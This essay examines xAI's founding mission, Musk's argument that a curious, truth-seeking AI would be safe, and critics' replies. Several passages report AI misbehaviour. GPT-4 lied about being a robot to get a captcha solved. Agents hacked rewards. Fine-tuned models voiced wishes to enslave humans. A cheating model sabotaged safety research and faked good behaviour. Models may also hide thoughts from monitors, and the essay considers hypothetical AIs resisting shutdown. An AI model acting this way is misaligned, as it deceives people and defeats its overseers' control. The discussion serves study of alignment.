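# xAI's founding mission, "to understand the true nature of the universe", and its reading as a reaction against AI ethics and trust-and-safety work

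## How xAI was founded and what its mission statement said

xAI is an American artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, announced on 12 July 2023. It makes Grok, a chatbot that it first released in November 2023 and built into the social network X, formerly Twitter. xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, and since October 2026 its official name has been SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

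At its launch, xAI said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk presented this as a way to make AI safe. Some commentators took it as a rejection of the AI ethics and content rules of the large technology companies. Others saw a laboratory for preventing human extinction, a commercial rival to OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), or a pitch to scientists Musk wanted to hire. A mission statement on a website commits a company to very little, so its significance depends largely on what xAI did afterward. The statement's history begins some months before the launch.

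### From a Nevada filing to a television interview

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and left its board in 2018. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 the press was reporting that Musk had begun recruiting researchers for a competitor. On 9 March 2023 he formed a Nevada company, X.AI Corp., with himself as director and his longtime adviser Jared Birchall as secretary, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press report that cites the state register. *Elon Musk launches new AI company to rival OpenAI* (Capelouto, 2023) follows The Wall Street Journal in dating the filing to April, but the register is better evidence.

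Later in March, when the company already legally existed, Musk signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and former OpenAI board member, told Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed such a letter while speeding up his own effort. The article also cites an April Financial Times report that Musk was sounding out investors in Tesla and SpaceX and had bought thousands of Nvidia processors, which are used to train large models.

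The first public version of the mission came on 17 April, when Fox News broadcast Tucker Carlson's interview with Musk. Musk said he would build an alternative to ChatGPT called "TruthGPT", which he described as a "maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". Fortune reported that he gave two reasons. He worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT "to be politically correct", and he thought an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. He also supported regulating AI.

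In April, the phrase about the universe described an AI system and appeared alongside a complaint about political correctness and a theory of how to avoid extinction. Three months later, xAI used the phrase to describe the company's mission, without the complaint or the theory.

### The launch page of 12 July

In a short announcement on its website, xAI (2023) wrote, "The goal of xAI is to understand the true nature of the universe." According to LatestLY, Musk wrote in an even shorter Twitter post that he was announcing the company "to understand reality".

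The rest of the page covers the team and one adviser, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. xAI described itself as separate from X Corp., the owner of Twitter, but said it would work closely with Twitter and Tesla. It also invited engineers and researchers to apply for jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The founding team consisted of Musk and eleven researchers and engineers, all of them men.

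| Founder | Came from | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX, Twitter | Co-founder of OpenAI |
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind, OpenAI | AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II |
| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind | Software for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | Minerva, a language model for mathematics |
| Christian Szegedy | Google | Batch normalisation, adversarial examples |
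| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Adam, a training method |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | AlphaStar |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | Computing infrastructure |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Computing infrastructure |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft Research | μTransfer, a way to carry training settings from small models to large ones |
| Guodong Zhang | University of Toronto | Effects of batch size on training |
| Zihang Dai | Google | Transformer-XL, a language model that handles longer texts |

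The group was strong by the standards of the field. Ba's paper on Adam, a rule for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers as it learns, was then the most cited in artificial intelligence, with about 95,000 citations according to Metz and McBride. Szegedy had helped discover adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Several others had worked on mathematical reasoning. xAI listed AI laboratories, a carmaker and a university as the group's past employers, but no physics institute or observatory.

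xAI did not explain on the page how it would go about understanding the universe. It named no question in physics, no method, no experiment and, as Capelouto pointed out on the day, no product. It also left out ethics, with no mention of bias, fairness, misuse or harm, and the word "safety" appeared only in the name of Hendrycks's organisation.

The mission statement's failure to name a beneficiary is only weak evidence that it was a reaction against AI ethics work. It does contrast with Google's 2018 AI principles, which included avoiding unfair bias, and with OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the intellectual work a human can) benefits all of humanity. But DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had for years used the motto "solve intelligence", which doesn't name a beneficiary either. The page also doesn't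 mention political correctness, which Musk had complained about in April. The evidence for reading the mission as a reaction therefore has to come from what Musk said around it, and he said a good deal that week.

### Two public conversations in three days

On the evening of the launch, Musk spent an hour on Twitter's live audio service, Spaces, with Representatives Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican. They discussed the future of AI and spent much of the time on China. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* reports his reason for starting the company. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". By this he meant an AI so curious about the universe that it would want to keep humanity around. He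 expected AI "smarter than any human at anything" within five or six years. He said lawmakers should spend a few years learning about the technology before moving to oversight in consultation with industry, a more patient position than the April interview might suggest.

The xAI team held a 90-minute event on Twitter Spaces on 14 July. Dang and Hu (2023) called it "often meandering" in *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla*. Hawley reports in *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries* that one participant at the event called the company's goal "vague, ambitious and not concrete enough".

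Musk disagreed. He said the goal was "really clear" because understanding the universe is the entire purpose of physics, and he also phrased it as "What the hell is really going on?" He said there was much that people did not understand or only thought they did. His example was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no massive evidence of aliens if the universe is almost 14 billion years old. He had never seen any such evidence, and he took this to suggest that consciousness is extremely rare.

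The Fermi paradox example partly answers the complaint by showing what kind of question xAI meant. It does not explain what xAI would do to make progress on that question, or how an outsider could tell whether it had succeeded. Musk came closest to offering a test when he said that no system deserves the name AGI until it has solved at least one fundamental question. The team also did not seem to have a single settled idea of what "the universe" meant. According to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site, Greg Yang wrote of an AI that would let everyone understand "our mathematical universe", a phrase that suits a company of machine-learning researchers interested in mathematics better than the search for aliens does.

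The launch page had not described any products, but at the event xAI said it planned tools for consumers and businesses. One team member hoped to share something about a first release within weeks. Asked whether xAI was competing with OpenAI and Google, Musk replied, "We're definitely competition." The company would train its models on public tweets. Musk also said that xAI, which was not publicly traded, was free of the ESG incentives that in his view push companies "in questionable directions", and that its AI would give answers that were not always politically correct.

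### AI ethics, trust and safety, ESG, AI safety and alignment

Remarks like these sweep together several kinds of work that different people do for different reasons.

AI ethics is research and company work on the harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, discrimination, opacity and a lack of accountability. Much of it is measurement. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a person is a man or a woman from a photograph of their face, and compared the errors by sex and skin colour. The programs were wrong at most 0.8 per cent of the time for lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 per cent of the time for darker-skinned women. An ethics team inside a company might test a program that sorts job applications in a similar way, by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and counting which ones get interviews.

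Trust and safety began in online services, before the current generation of AI. The term covers the staff and rules a service uses to limit abuse, illegal material and other harmful content. For example, a moderator reviews posts that users have reported and decides which break the rules on harassment. Software compares each uploaded picture with a database of known images of child sexual abuse, and the company reports any match, as American law requires.

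ESG stands for environmental, social and governance criteria, which investors and others use to judge companies on something besides profit. Ratings firms score companies on factors such as their emissions, labour disputes and the make-up of their boards. In May 2022 the index provider S&P dropped Tesla from the ESG version of its S&P 500 index, partly over allegations of racial discrimination at a Tesla factory, and Musk called ESG a scam. ESG isn't specific to AI, but Musk counted it among the pressures that lead large companies to make their chatbots cautious.

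AI safety, as Hendrycks's organisation uses the term, is work to prevent severe harm from AI systems, up to loss of human control and extinction. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023, a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether early versions could copy themselves to other computers and gather money and resources. They could not do so reliably. During the tests, however, the model asked a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

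Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. This is difficult even in simple cases. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that scoring points would go along with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. In everyday alignment work on chatbots, people compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

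That procedure came out of alignment research, and companies soon used it for trust and safety as well. A chatbot learns to avoid slurs if the people who compare its answers are instructed to mark them down, and it can learn in the same way to avoid falsehoods that those people recognise. This training, filters and written instructions to the model together make up a chatbot's guardrails, the measures that stop it from producing certain outputs. Musk's criticism of ChatGPT concerned one use of the method, and a company that wanted a "truth-seeking" chatbot would probably have to use the same method with different instructions.

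### Two camps in 2023

In 2023, many of the people who worried about biased software and those who worried about software escaping human control strongly disliked each other, though an outsider might expect them to be allies.

The pause letter that Musk signed in March cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, widely known as the "stochastic parrots" paper. Gebru, who had lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, wrote it with the linguist Emily Bender and others. Within days of the letter's publication, they published a reply. They argued that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and passed over the harm that companies were doing to people, including exploiting workers and making flawed automated decisions. They also attacked the letter's roots in longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now.

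Some people in AI safety were also dismissive of AI ethics. In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn about AI, told CNN that the concerns of earlier Google critics such as Gebru were less existentially serious than his own. Later that month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind signed it. People in AI safety saw this as a breakthrough. Many in AI ethics thought the companies responsible for present harms were shifting attention to future ones, which nobody could sue them for.

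Both quarrels appeared in the coverage of xAI's launch. ACS described the Center for AI Safety as a promoter of "the long-termist ideology", a label the center's staff would be unlikely to choose. Reporters also asked Hoffman about the absence of women from the founding team, and he answered that the industry needed "inclusive voices". That question belongs to AI ethics, and Hendrycks's presence on the page did not address it.

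The division between AI ethics and AI safety was never complete. Some researchers worked on both, and both camps wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the companies' systems. But the division was deep enough that a founder could scorn AI ethics and still claim, without obvious contradiction, to care more about AI safety than his rivals did. Within about four months, Musk signed the pause letter, took advice from Hendrycks and complained about political correctness. Evidence that xAI's mission was aimed against AI ethics therefore doesn't show that it was also aimed against AI safety.

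### Mergers and new names

xAI began as a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a declared public benefit alongside profit, but gave up that status by May 2024. On 28 March 2025 it bought X Corp. in a share exchange that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. The deal ended the separation between the two companies that xAI had promised on its launch page, and both became parts of X.AI Holdings Corp.

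SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, at a valuation of $250 billion. The last of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by the end of March. In May, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and that Grok and X would form SpaceX's AI division, called SpaceXAI. The new logo appeared on 6 July, and Moon (2026) reported the rebrand the next day in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

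That name lasted three months. On 29 September, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents. On 4 October, a user on X asked Musk whether SpaceXAI could become SpaceXSI, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." He gave no date, and the company's account still had the old name at the time (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

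The change still came quickly. The new name was on the company's website by 12 October, the date of SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), which offers Grok, X and the programming tool Cursor as one package. The company's contracts now use the name too. Under the 27 October version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), a person who opens Grok makes an agreement with SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas.

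## Musk's argument that a curious, truth-seeking AI would be safe

Musk has given the same reason for the mission through every change in xAI's owner and name. He says an AI that wants to understand the universe is less likely to destroy humanity. He set out the full argument, which has six premises, at the Twitter Spaces event of 14 July 2023 and in remarks soon afterward.

1. Nobody can stop the development of superintelligence, so it is better to take part than to watch.
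2. An AI that wants to understand the universe will find humanity more interesting than its absence.
3. An AI that finds humanity interesting will preserve it.
4. Programming morality into an AI raises the question of whose morality.
5. A programmed morality can flip into its opposite.
6. Forcing an AI to lie is dangerous.

In Musk's argument, curiosity is what would make the AI safe. The remarks about morality and lying are meant to rule out the usual alternative, training an AI to behave well by human standards. In a summary of the event that a reader reposted in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, xAI described truth-seeking as minimising the error between what you think is true and what is actually true.

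Musk called this the best thing he could come up with. On 17 July 2023, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published a long reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, on Astral Codex Ten. He liked the spirit of the plan and allowed that it might be a first draft, but he thought that xAI could not build a maximally curious AI and that it would be bad if it did.

### Taking part in what nobody can stop

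Musk said at the event that a spectator can do little about the outcome, but a participant can build a competitor that may turn out better than Google DeepMind or OpenAI (Hawley). He also wanted to avoid a "unipolar" future in which one company monopolises AI, according to Shin's *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023).

But each new participant speeds up the AI race, as Musk's own history illustrates. He helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that OpenAI's commercial turn had set off the fiercest arms race in the field, and that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its main theme, had worsened the contest for computing power. The remarks appear in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (October 2026), an edited Chinese translation, so the wording is approximate. Another well-meaning entrant might do better,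 but the earlier ones give little reason to expect it.

Some people also dispute the claim that nobody can stop the technology. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence, responded to a later version of Musk's argument by saying that people can still call for an international ban. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Bensinger admitted that a ban is not the default outcome. But calling the technology inevitable is a forecast of what governments will do, and Musk has some influence over whether it comes true because he has unusual access to governments.

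### Why interest does not amount to care

Musk based his case for a curious AI on the claim that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than humanity. It is hard to disagree with that, but whether it means a curious AI would keep us safe is a separate question. Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies."

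In his longer answer, Alexander considers what a curious superintelligence might do with humanity. Musk hoped for an age of plenty, but the AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. It might also find both interesting and run an experiment in which half of humanity lives well and the other half suffers as the control group. Or it might prefer to keep people in tanks and poke at them. Even if human flourishing did interest it, that interest might not last. Alexander wrote that scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and once they had found out, they went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

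Keeping society intact may also be an inefficient way to study people. An AI could use fewer resources by dissecting a few thousand of them, learning the basic principles and simulating the rest, perhaps as crudely as the game SimCity simulates its citizens. Humanity would also have to stay more interesting than anything the AI could replace it with. After a thousand years of studying humans, the AI might find a race of sentient lizard-people more interesting.

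Alexander also doubted that the AI would be curious about the same parts of us that interest us. If our fingerprints were complex and our food culture simple, it might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. He predicted that it would scan all humans, vaporise the originals, run its simulations, lose interest and take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

Most of these cases are comic, but the logic is sound. In nearly all of them, the AI finds humans interesting, and people die or suffer anyway. Musk could answer that he only said curiosity was "probably" the safest approach. He would still need a reason to think kind outcomes are more likely than cruel ones, and his comparison of humans with asteroids doesn't provide one.

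In the online discussion of xAI's launch, one commenter noted that a "maximally curious" AI resembles the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's work on open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new things without a fixed goal. Their method, novelty search, rewards a program for doing something unlike what it has done before. When they tested it on simulated robots in a maze full of misleading dead ends, the robots rewarded for novelty found the exit far more often than robots rewarded for getting closer to it, which kept running into the dead ends.

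The comparison makes Musk's idea look less eccentric, but it also shows a further danger. One of the most novel things a curious AI can do is modify itself and see how that feels. The usual alignment methods, which try to install a chosen goal and keep it in place, would probably not work on such an AI. The commenter thought xAI would need new methods to make it consider the interests of sentient beings, and especially to keep it from tormenting them in ways it finds interesting. The proposal would therefore create work for safety researchers, although Musk had presented it as a solution.

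### What a reward for curiosity would teach

Alexander's other main objection was that nobody knows how to make a maximally curious AI. He recalled that around 2010 people debated the goals of future AIs as if a programmer would type the right one into a file. Developers now steer an AI with rewards, but usually many aims fit those rewards, so the AI can learn one they didn't intend, as OpenAI's boat-racing program did.

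Suppose a developer wants to reward an AI for curiosity and tests it with 100 questions about a valley, such as where the river bends and what the villagers plant. The AI can answer 20 at the start. It then explores, retakes the test and earns one point for each additional correct answer. If it surveys the valley thoroughly and answers 90, it earns 70 points. At least three different aims would lead to the same survey and the same score, so the test may not measure curiosity even though it looks reasonable.

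| What the AI has come to want | What it does in training | What it does once it can change things |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the valley | Surveys the valley | Goes on surveying |
| To be right about everything in the valley | Surveys the valley | Clears the valley until there is nothing to be wrong about |
| To score well on the test | Surveys the valley | Takes over the writing of the questions |

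During training the AI can only look, so the developer cannot tell which aim it has. The difference becomes obvious once the AI has bulldozers. An AI that flattens the valley can answer all 100 questions, because the answer to each is now "nothing", and it earns 80 points, ten more than the honest explorer. In Alexander's own, larger-scale example, an AI uncovers Mayan cities, sends probes to the moons of Neptune and passes every test of curiosity. It later destroys the solar system, because an empty one contains no unknown facts.

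A different test, such as rewarding the AI for surprise, would not obviously help, because random noise is always surprising, while people become predictable to anyone who studies them for long enough. In information theory, each toss of a fair coin yields one bit of surprise. A person choosing between two options yields about 0.47 bits on average if the AI can predict the choice nine times in ten. By this measure, a coin-tossing machine is about twice as interesting as the person.

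OpenAI researchers saw a harmless version of this in 2018. They put an agent that was rewarded for surprise into a virtual maze with a television, and it tended to stop exploring and flip through the channels. Alexander suspected that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something people would find very boring would score higher than people do.

He acknowledged that this problem is no worse for Musk than for anyone else, since a developer who rewards obedience or kindness may also get a trait that only resembles it. But he thought curiosity would be harder to get right in practice. Obedient AI is useful now, so companies can find its faults while the systems are still weak, and he did not see how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. (xAI has since avoided this problem by selling Grok as an assistant that does what people ask, much like its rivals.) Many researchers also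 hope to use a slightly superhuman AI to solve alignment, but a curious one might prefer to study something else, such as insects. He worried most about near misses, because a system that just fails to be curious in the good way could easily turn out to enjoy vivisection.

### Whose morality, and who can take it back

Alexander agreed with Musk most about programmed morality. He found it "creepy" to build the values of one culture into an AI. He argued that even people who like the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 should worry about fixing them in place, because this could prevent further moral progress like the rejection of slavery, which most people once accepted.

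But someone still decides what the AI will want, and under Musk's plan that person can't change the decision later. Alexander argued that if Musk first builds an AI that follows his orders, he can tell it to be maximally curious, and if it starts vivisecting people, he can tell it to stop and it will. If he builds the curious AI first, it has no reason to obey that order.

This is the most practical of Alexander's arguments, but it depends on an AI that reliably follows orders, which he said nobody yet knew how to build. Obedience also gives power to whoever gives the orders. Alexander hoped that many people would have their own AIs and that governments would keep one another in check, roughly as now. At xAI, Musk would hold much of that power. SpaceX told investors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its share offering, that he would be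 able to control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of the board. Alexander gave Musk credit for not wanting to be a dictator. An AI with good values of its own would be one protection against dictatorship, if it could be built.

Alexander wanted such an AI eventually. He imagined a written constitution telling it to follow the idea of morality found in human literature, or whatever Dostoevsky, Martin Luther King, Mother Teresa and the philosopher Peter Singer would conclude together if they were superintelligent and free of bias. He didn't think developers should start there, because he thought they would get it wrong. For now, he wanted Musk to do the same "extremely boring" basic research as everyone else on getting an AI to follow instructions at all.

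### Waluigi and emergent misalignment

Musk's other complaint about programmed morality is that training a model to be good risks producing the opposite. The complaint is named after the Super Mario character Waluigi, the opposite of the heroic Luigi, and Musk said that making Luigi risks making Waluigi. To train a model to be good, a developer has to give it some internal representation of goodness. If that representation is a direction in the model's internal space, a vector *v*, then the opposite direction, −*v*, also exists, and a small disturbance could flip the sign.

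Alexander thought the theory was famous mainly because of its name. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism, so he suggested a test: ask ChatGPT for good things about a series of ordinary historical figures and then, once it had settled into a pattern, about Hitler. In his experience it refused, and it never switched to endorsing Nazism. He also thought the theory ought to apply to people, but moral education doesn't seem to turn many people into the opposite of what they were taught to be, apart from a few rebellious children of strict households.

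Alexander's last point is that if training a value into an AI risks producing the opposite value, then training curiosity risks producing an AI that hates interesting things. He imagined one that sterilises the Earth to replace its repulsively interesting cities with moon dust. The Waluigi theory is a reason to worry about every trained value, so it doesn't favour curiosity over kindness.

The evidence has changed a good deal since 2023. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that they had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original model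 gave none. The researchers named this "emergent misalignment". The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

This is closer to a Waluigi than anything Alexander had seen. A narrow intervention changed the model's character broadly, so his remark that the effect is very hard to produce in real life is out of date.

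Musk's more specific premise is that moral training itself creates the opposite of what it intends. The evidence goes against him. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers produced emergent misalignment in models that had never had safety training. Inside an affected model, they found a pattern of activity that they called a "toxic persona", which was strongest on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. This persona seems to come from the human writing that every such model learns from before anyone tries to make it good. A company that skipped the moral training would still have the persona in its model, and would have done less to suppress it. The same researchers could usually restore good behaviour with a few hundred examples of correct answers. Alexander was wrong about how rare the effect would be, but his conclusion that it is no argument for curiosity holds up better than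 Musk's premise.

### HAL 9000 and the danger of teaching an AI to lie

Musk takes his warning about lying from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The computer HAL 9000 has orders to take a crew of astronauts to a monolith and to keep its nature secret from them. As Musk tells it, HAL satisfies both orders by deciding to deliver the crew dead. He concludes that people should never make an AI lie, and in 2023 he applied this to training AI to be politically correct.

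Mowshowitz was baffled by this reading. To him the story is about a machine that gives people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Clarke's novel largely supports Musk's reading, since it attributes HAL's breakdown to a conflict between truth and concealment. But in the novel HAL turns on the crew when they threaten to disconnect it, and Alexander feared that a curious AI would also not let people switch it off.

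The fine-tuning experiments support Musk better here than on Waluigi. Some of the models in OpenAI's study became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers about subjects such as health or car maintenance. Training a model to say false things in one field can evidently make it behave worse in others. However, the wrong answers were harmful advice. Musk treats political correctness as a form of lying, but a chatbot that is tactful or openly declines a question isn't saying anything false, so the results apply only when political correctness does involve lying.

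Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Musk for the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, pointed to a source of lies other than political correctness. Most of the computing power in training goes into getting models to solve problems, and little of it has to do with politics. A model that is rewarded when its program passes a test may learn to delete the test and report success, which developers call reward hacking. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. A company could remove all political correctness from its chatbot and still have a model that cheats and lies about it.

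Musk replied that "Reality is the best verifier", because a rocket with a design error blows up. Patel agreed that an AI must know the physics, but worried that it could know the physics perfectly and still deceive people about what it had built. Lying well also requires accurate beliefs, so making an AI's beliefs more accurate does not by itself make it report them honestly.

When Patel asked for a technical approach, Musk said that xAI was working on "debuggers", tools that would trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin, down to a single artificial neuron if necessary. He praised Anthropic's work on this. The idea is sensible, and it would help whether or not the AI's goal was curiosity. Mowshowitz suspected that Musk wanted to go further and train models on what the tools find. Many safety researchers warn against that, because punishing a model for the bad thoughts the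 tools detect may teach it to hide them.

### How Musk restated the argument in 2025 and 2026

Musk was still making this argument when xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that he asked whether an intelligence far beyond ours would be "bad or good for humanity". He thought it would most likely be good, but said that if not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He also compared AI to a child genius who should be raised to be truthful and honourable. That November he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that truth, curiosity and a sense of beauty mattered most. Honour and beauty are values that people disagree about, so by adding them Musk was again choosing a morality for the AI.

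Musk gave a much fuller version of the argument in his February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that to understand the universe you have to be curious and you have to exist, so an AI with that aim will want more intelligence in the universe, of more kinds and for longer. He said it will also want to know where humanity is going, and so will want humanity to continue. Patel objected that understanding, spreading intelligence and spreading humans seem like three separate aims. Mowshowitz was harsher, writing that if any mind at all may do the understanding, the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". An AI could also make the universe easier to understand by simplifying it.

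Musk had a new answer to the worry that an AI might find something else more interesting than humans. He argued that wiping out humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This argument is better than the one about asteroids because it weighs what the AI would gain against what it would lose. It gives a reason to think an AI would be less likely to kill us just for our atoms. But Musk assumed that the robots would be identical. Patel suggested a million different varieties, and Mowshowitz asked why an AI that valued variety would not build it. The argument also doesn't rule out the scenarios with tanks and control groups, in which the AI keeps humans around and gets plenty of information from them.

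Patel also asked about chimpanzees, which humans have not helped to spread despite being curious about the universe. Musk answered that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead set up protected zones for them. That is true, but the protection came largely from people who cared about the animals, and curiosity has also led people to harm them. American laboratories used chimpanzees in invasive medical experiments for decades, and the National Institutes of Health stopped supporting that research only in 2015.

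The two also disagreed about whether seeking truth makes people good. Patel pointed to the physicists who served the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany. Musk replied that people stuck in such a system need not believe in it, and that the Nazis had put the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun on death row for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944 and held him for about two weeks, but he then went back to building missiles with slave labour. If anything, his case shows that a person can be rigorous about engineering and indifferent to the harm it does.

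Musk now went further than Alexander had on control. He told Patel that if there is a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be foolish to assume that humans can stay in charge. On that view, Alexander's "Stop!" would not work for long. Musk may be right, but if nobody can correct the AI later, its makers have to get its values right beforehand. When Patel pressed him on how, Musk said only that these were probabilities and that trying was better than not trying. He did not claim to have solved the problem of reward or the problems closely related to it.

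SpaceX's share-offering documents from mid-2026 contain a small but significant change of wording. According to a translated excerpt on ChainCatcher, the company made understanding the true nature of the universe part of its own mission, and described Grok as a truth-seeking model based on Musk's mission to help *humanity* understand the universe. On that wording, a universe without people would be a failure, however well a machine understood it, which addresses Mowshowitz's point about whose understanding counts. However, the wording was written for investors and doesn't determine how a model is trained.

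By July Musk had also changed his mind about pausing superintelligence, which he had said in 2023 he would do if he could. APN's Russian-language article *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026) reports that he told The Economist it would probably be better not to press a stop button even if there were one, because the most likely outcome was amazing abundance for everyone. In the interview he still put the risk of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and his advice was to "enjoy the ride".

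The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk whether he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of blowing up and killing him. He said yes, according to Zhao's *马斯克最新访谈*, and added that all we can do is reduce the odds of a bad result. But a rocket passenger accepts the risk for himself, while building superintelligence would also endanger people who are neither xAI's customers nor its competitors. And if Musk would build superintelligence even if he could prevent it, he can't defend building it by saying he has no choice.

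In August, Musk told the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become uncontrollable, so SpaceX's AI division had to build it before other companies did. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), Futurism called this nonsense, since it should not matter who builds something nobody can control. But if, as the rest of Musk's theory implies, an AI keeps its initial values after its makers lose control, it matters very much who makes it. The argument then depends on whether xAI can give an AI the right values. It is also odd for Musk to aim to be first, since he entered the field to prevent a unipolar world.

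In the October conversation with Isaacson, Musk made two more points about safety that do not depend on curiosity. He proposed that each leading company give its main rivals full access to a new model a week before release, because competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults. If they found, for example, that it could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the developer would have to delay the release and fix the model. He doubted that OpenAI could join, because he does not trust its leadership. He also warned, in Huxiu's account, that an AI that learns from countless stories about machines destroying humanity may absorb the plot. This warning fits the experiments on toxic personas much better than the Waluigi argument did.

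On 1 December 2026 Tablet magazine released another long interview with Musk, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (December 2026) presents in translation. He traced the mission to an existential crisis at about twelve and to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer finds that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, but nobody knows the question. He concluded that we should expand consciousness until we know what to ask. But he also suggested that AI should have a new goal, to maximise the overall freedom of action of all humanity. That is a moral goal, and somebody would have to decide whose freedom counts when two people want incompatible things. It also resembles a rule Alexander proposed in 2023. When his imagined panel of moral thinkers disagreed, the AI was to favour whichever view left people the most freedom to make their own decisions.

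## The case that the mission was a reaction against AI ethics and trust-and-safety work

Much of the coverage in July 2023 focused on Musk's politics rather than his theory of safety. The day after the launch, Entrepreneur magazine published Breen's *Elon Musk Announces New Anti-'Woke' Company for 'Understanding the Universe'* (2023). The culture magazine Dazed presented xAI as the "based" alternative Musk had called for in February to "woke" AI tools. ("Based" is internet slang, common on the right, for someone who says what they think regardless of who objects.) In August, The Guardian's *Technology And The 'Truth'* (2023) quoted the mission and reported that Musk's criticism of existing models as "too woke" had added to "a larger rightwing rallying cry".

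This reading combines three claims that need different evidence. Musk's own words establish that he objected to moral and political limits on what AI models say. They also give some support to the claim that he counted freedom from ESG pressure as an advantage of xAI. The boldest claim, that xAI rejected the practice of hiring ethics and trust-and-safety staff, rests mainly on inference from what he did at Twitter before xAI existed.

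### Limits on what a chatbot may say

On 16 December 2022, sixteen days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Musk wrote that the danger of training AI to be "woke – in other words, lie" was deadly. *Elon Musk is working on a rival to the ‘woke’ A.I. company* (Prakash, 2023) reproduces the post. According to the technology site EM360Tech, Musk was replying to a user who had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "turn off the woke settings for GPT".

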